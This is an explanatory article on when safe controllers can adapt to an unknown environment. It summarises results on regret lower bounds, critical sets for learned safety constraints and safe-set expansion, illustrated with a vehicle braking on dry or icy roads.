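*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies when safe learning can lead to good performance. Engineers start with a set of environments that they believe includes the true one. The controller may adapt as data arrive, but its probability of any safety violation over T steps must be at most η in every environment in the set.

The paper compares this controller with an oracle, a safe controller that knows the true environment θ from the start. The difference in expected total reward is the regret:

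R(π; θ) = J*(θ) − J(π; θ),

where J* is the oracle's reward. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step tends to zero. If it grows in proportion to T, the controller never catches up.

### A vehicle on a dry or icy road

Suppose a vehicle makes 1,000 trips along a road and must stop within 50 m at the end of each. The road is either dry, with a maximum braking rate of 8 m/s², or icy, with a maximum of 1 m/s², and it stays the same on every trip. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, so the highest safe speed is 28.3 m/s on the dry road and 10 m/s on ice. If the surface is unknown, the vehicle can safely start at 10 m/s.

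It can also brake hard at 5 m/s. It would stop after 1.6 m on the dry road or 12.5 m on ice, so the test is safe on both surfaces and distinguishes them. Braking more gently than 1 m/s² would not distinguish them, because both surfaces allow it.

If the sensor is very noisy, one test isn't enough. Suppose its error has a standard deviation of 7 m/s² and the permitted risk η is one in a million. The vehicle can repeat the test until its measurements are a million times more probable on a dry road than on ice. On ice, the chance of ever reaching that ratio is at most one in a million. On a dry road, reaching it takes about 30 tests on average, so the vehicle can make most of its 1,000 trips at full speed.

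Now suppose the road is a narrow bridge, where hard braking on ice makes the vehicle skid over the edge at any speed. Only gentle braking is safe, and it produces the same measurements on both surfaces. The vehicle must therefore drive at 10 m/s on every trip, even if the bridge is dry and the oracle would drive 18.3 m/s faster. Driving at 28.3 m/s and braking hard would reveal the surface, but too late to stop on ice.

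### Evidence has to come before commitment

Saligrama calls an action a commitment if it leaves no safe way to continue in at least one environment that is still possible. For the vehicle, driving at 28.3 m/s is a commitment to the dry road, and only evidence from before it drives at that speed can justify doing so.

The paper measures this evidence by the KL divergence between the data that the controller would collect in the two environments before committing. Let I be the largest divergence that any safe controller can achieve, α the highest permitted probability of committing in the dangerous environment, and G the reward available only through commitment. The main theorem then implies

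R ≥ G · (½ · e⁻ᴵ − α),

minus a small correction for rewards earned in unsafe runs. If I stays bounded however long the controller runs, and α and the correction become negligible, a fixed share of G remains out of reach.

A slightly wider bridge gives a case between the two above. Suppose the vehicle has 1 m to spare, each hard-braking test on ice moves it 10 cm sideways, and it cannot measure this drift. It can safely make ten tests. Each adds 0.5 to the divergence, so I = 5, and the formula guarantees a loss of at least just 0.3 percent of G. A sharper version of the theorem shows that the vehicle must stay slow on a dry bridge with probability at least 0.59. Even the best statistical test would leave it slow with probability 0.94, so the simple formula can greatly understate the problem.

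A better sensor can remove the limit. If the vehicle could measure its sideways position, it could run a few tests, stop, and then measure the resulting drift as many times as needed. Saligrama demonstrates this with a machine that can safely heat up by only a limited amount. A sensor that measures how much more the machine can safely heat up keeps providing evidence, whereas recording only the immediate response provides a limited amount.

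Recovery between tests also helps. Without it, the machine can safely collect a divergence of at most 1 with the paper's settings, but it needs about 13.8 for 1,000 steps. If it regains 0.1 units of headroom per step, it can collect 51.

### When safe tests are enough

The paper also proves that a controller can approach the oracle's performance under five conditions:

- The unknown parameter stays fixed.
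- The controller can repeat a safe experiment from the same starting state.
- The first experiment is informative.
- A smaller error in the estimate means a smaller loss of reward.
- Rewards are bounded.

If each experiment adds enough information and the loss is at most proportional to the error, regret grows no faster than √(T · log T).

In Saligrama's example, a vehicle starts 1 unit from a wall, and its braking strength is known only to lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The true value is 1, so the highest safe speed is 1.41, but assuming the weakest braking limits the vehicle to 1.00. The controller instead uses the lower end of a confidence interval for the braking strength. After 100 trips, the interval's margin is about 0.19, which typically permits a speed of about 1.27.

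A controller that uses the estimate without a margin goes too fast on about half its trips. More measurements reduce the excess speed but not how often it occurs. By the eleventh trip, the probability of at least one violation is 82 percent.

A system can also adapt partially when it has only narrowed down the fault. In another simulation, one of eight components was faulty, and the controller could check them 36 times before it had to act. It narrowed the possible faulty components to 3.6 on average and earned 0.39 per step. Treating all eight as faulty earned 0.16, and the oracle earned 1.

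These results do not give a complete test of whether safe adaptation is possible. Saligrama points out that it may be impossible even when information is plentiful, because ruling out different environments may require different experiments, and there may be no single safe controller that can run them all. The positive theorem covers only one unknown number, so it does not apply to a drone whose load, battery and weather all change.

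The guarantee also depends on the initial set including the actual road surface. If the set omits polished ice with a braking limit of 0.5 m/s² and the vehicle meets it, the vehicle would need 100 m to stop from its supposedly safe speed of 10 m/s. Adding polished ice to the set restores the guarantee but lowers the starting speed to 7.1 m/s.

### Where a learned constraint has to be correct

Safe adaptation doesn't require knowing whether every action is safe if the system will never take most of them. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) identifies which errors matter when a filter replaces a policy's action with the closest permitted one.

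Suppose the vehicle on ice is safe at any speed up to 10 m/s and its policy outputs 12. The closest safe speed is 10, a change of 2. The constraint must permit 10 and exclude every unsafe speed at least as close to 12, which means everything above 10 and up to 14. These speeds form the critical set for this state. The constraint may wrongly permit 20 or forbid 5, because the filter would still output 10.

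In general, the critical set contains the state-action pairs that eventually lead to failure but are at least as close to the policy's request as the best safe action. An action is safe if the system can avoid failure for ever after taking it, so the definition accounts for momentum. By the theorem, a constraint that includes the best safe actions gives the same behaviour as a perfect one if and only if it excludes the whole critical set.

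Massiani and colleagues tested this on a toy hovering craft with one state variable and one control. The program followed its policy, learned from failures and collected 196 samples over 20 episodes. The learned constraint excluded 43 percent of the safe state-action pairs, but on average the resulting action differed from the best safe one by only 2 percent of the control range. The craft failed four times during learning, so although the result reduces the exploration needed, it does not make exploration safe.

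Adaptation can also make a harmless error dangerous. If the vehicle's policy later requests 18 m/s, the filter that wrongly permits 20 will output 20 instead of 10. Massiani and colleagues note that the critical set changes with the policy and leave open how this affects the amount of data needed.

### How a known safe start can grow

To avoid failures while learning, a system needs a safe starting point and grounds for applying its experience elsewhere. Roderick and colleagues provide those grounds with analogies, which are known limits on how much the dynamics can differ between two state-action pairs. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises close to the ground. Similarly, the vehicle could test its brakes in an empty car park before crossing the narrow bridge, if engineers knew that the two surfaces were the same.

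One algorithm starts with a set of safe state-action pairs and tries a new pair only after experience with similar pairs shows that it can return to the safe set. With high probability, it takes no dangerous action during a run of any length. It needs to know in advance which actions are immediately dangerous, but it learns which ones lead to danger in later steps.

Smoothness can play the same role as an analogy. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, start with at least one control, a complete plan of action with adjustable settings, that they know to be safe. They also assume that the system can return to its starting conditions and that its behaviour changes smoothly with time and the control settings. Their method repeats three steps:

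1. It runs a permitted control several times and estimates the probabilities of being in the safe region and of being able to reset.
2. It uses these results to predict the same probabilities for similar controls, with a margin for uncertainty.
3. It permits controls whose cautious predictions are high enough, and tries the most uncertain one next.

The method resembles SafeOpt but also learns how the system moves. In the experiment, a simulated vehicle had to stay inside a square despite random disturbances and end near its starting point. Brogat-Motte and colleagues gave the program one safe control and ran 1,000 iterations, which took about 32 minutes. They varied the permitted probabilities of being unsafe and of failing to reset, then measured how well the model predicted safety across 1,000 controls.

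| Permitted probability | Mean squared error of safety predictions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.701 |
| 0.3 | 0.522 |
| 0.5 | 0.374 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

An error of 0.701 is very large, since predicting a probability of 0.5 for every control would give an error of at most 0.25. The strict limit kept the program close to its starting control, so it learned little about other controls. Exploration can stop where controls only just meet the limit, even if there are better safe controls beyond them.

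The limit applies to each moment, not to a whole run, so even with a limit of 0.1, every run could be unsafe at some point. The theorem also requires known bounds on how irregular the safety and reset probabilities can be, but the team set the exploration parameters by judgement.

Other versions of this approach assume different prior knowledge. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) expands an initial safe set in systems where each action has a single fixed outcome. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) starts with a safe set and a set of possible dynamics, and proves that its algorithm explores as far as safety permits, up to a chosen tolerance.

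### What this means for methods without a model

None of these results requires a full dynamics model. The vehicle only had to distinguish two surfaces, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues start without a model of the dynamics or the safety probabilities. But a method that guarantees safety from the first step has to rule out dangerous possibilities through something like a known safe action, a smoothness limit or earlier experience.

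SPoRt gets this information from recorded runs of the base policy. It can bound the new policy's risk without a model because the base policy has already been run, at some risk, in the same environment.

Methods that limit only average harm, such as Constrained Policy Optimization, can avoid Saligrama's lower bound. The bound depends on allowing only a small probability of committing in the dangerous environment, and a budget for total violations does not necessarily keep that probability small. In a related learning problem, such a budget makes near-optimal learning possible. On the narrow bridge, a vehicle using such a method could brake hard to find out whether the surface is dry, but it could be lost if the surface is icy.

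SafeAdapt can preserve the safe moves on the old lake without dangerous experiments because its labels already identify them. No algorithm could guarantee a safe first move on an unmapped new lake from those labels alone. The guarantee would require new information, such as a map or a set of cells known to be safe.
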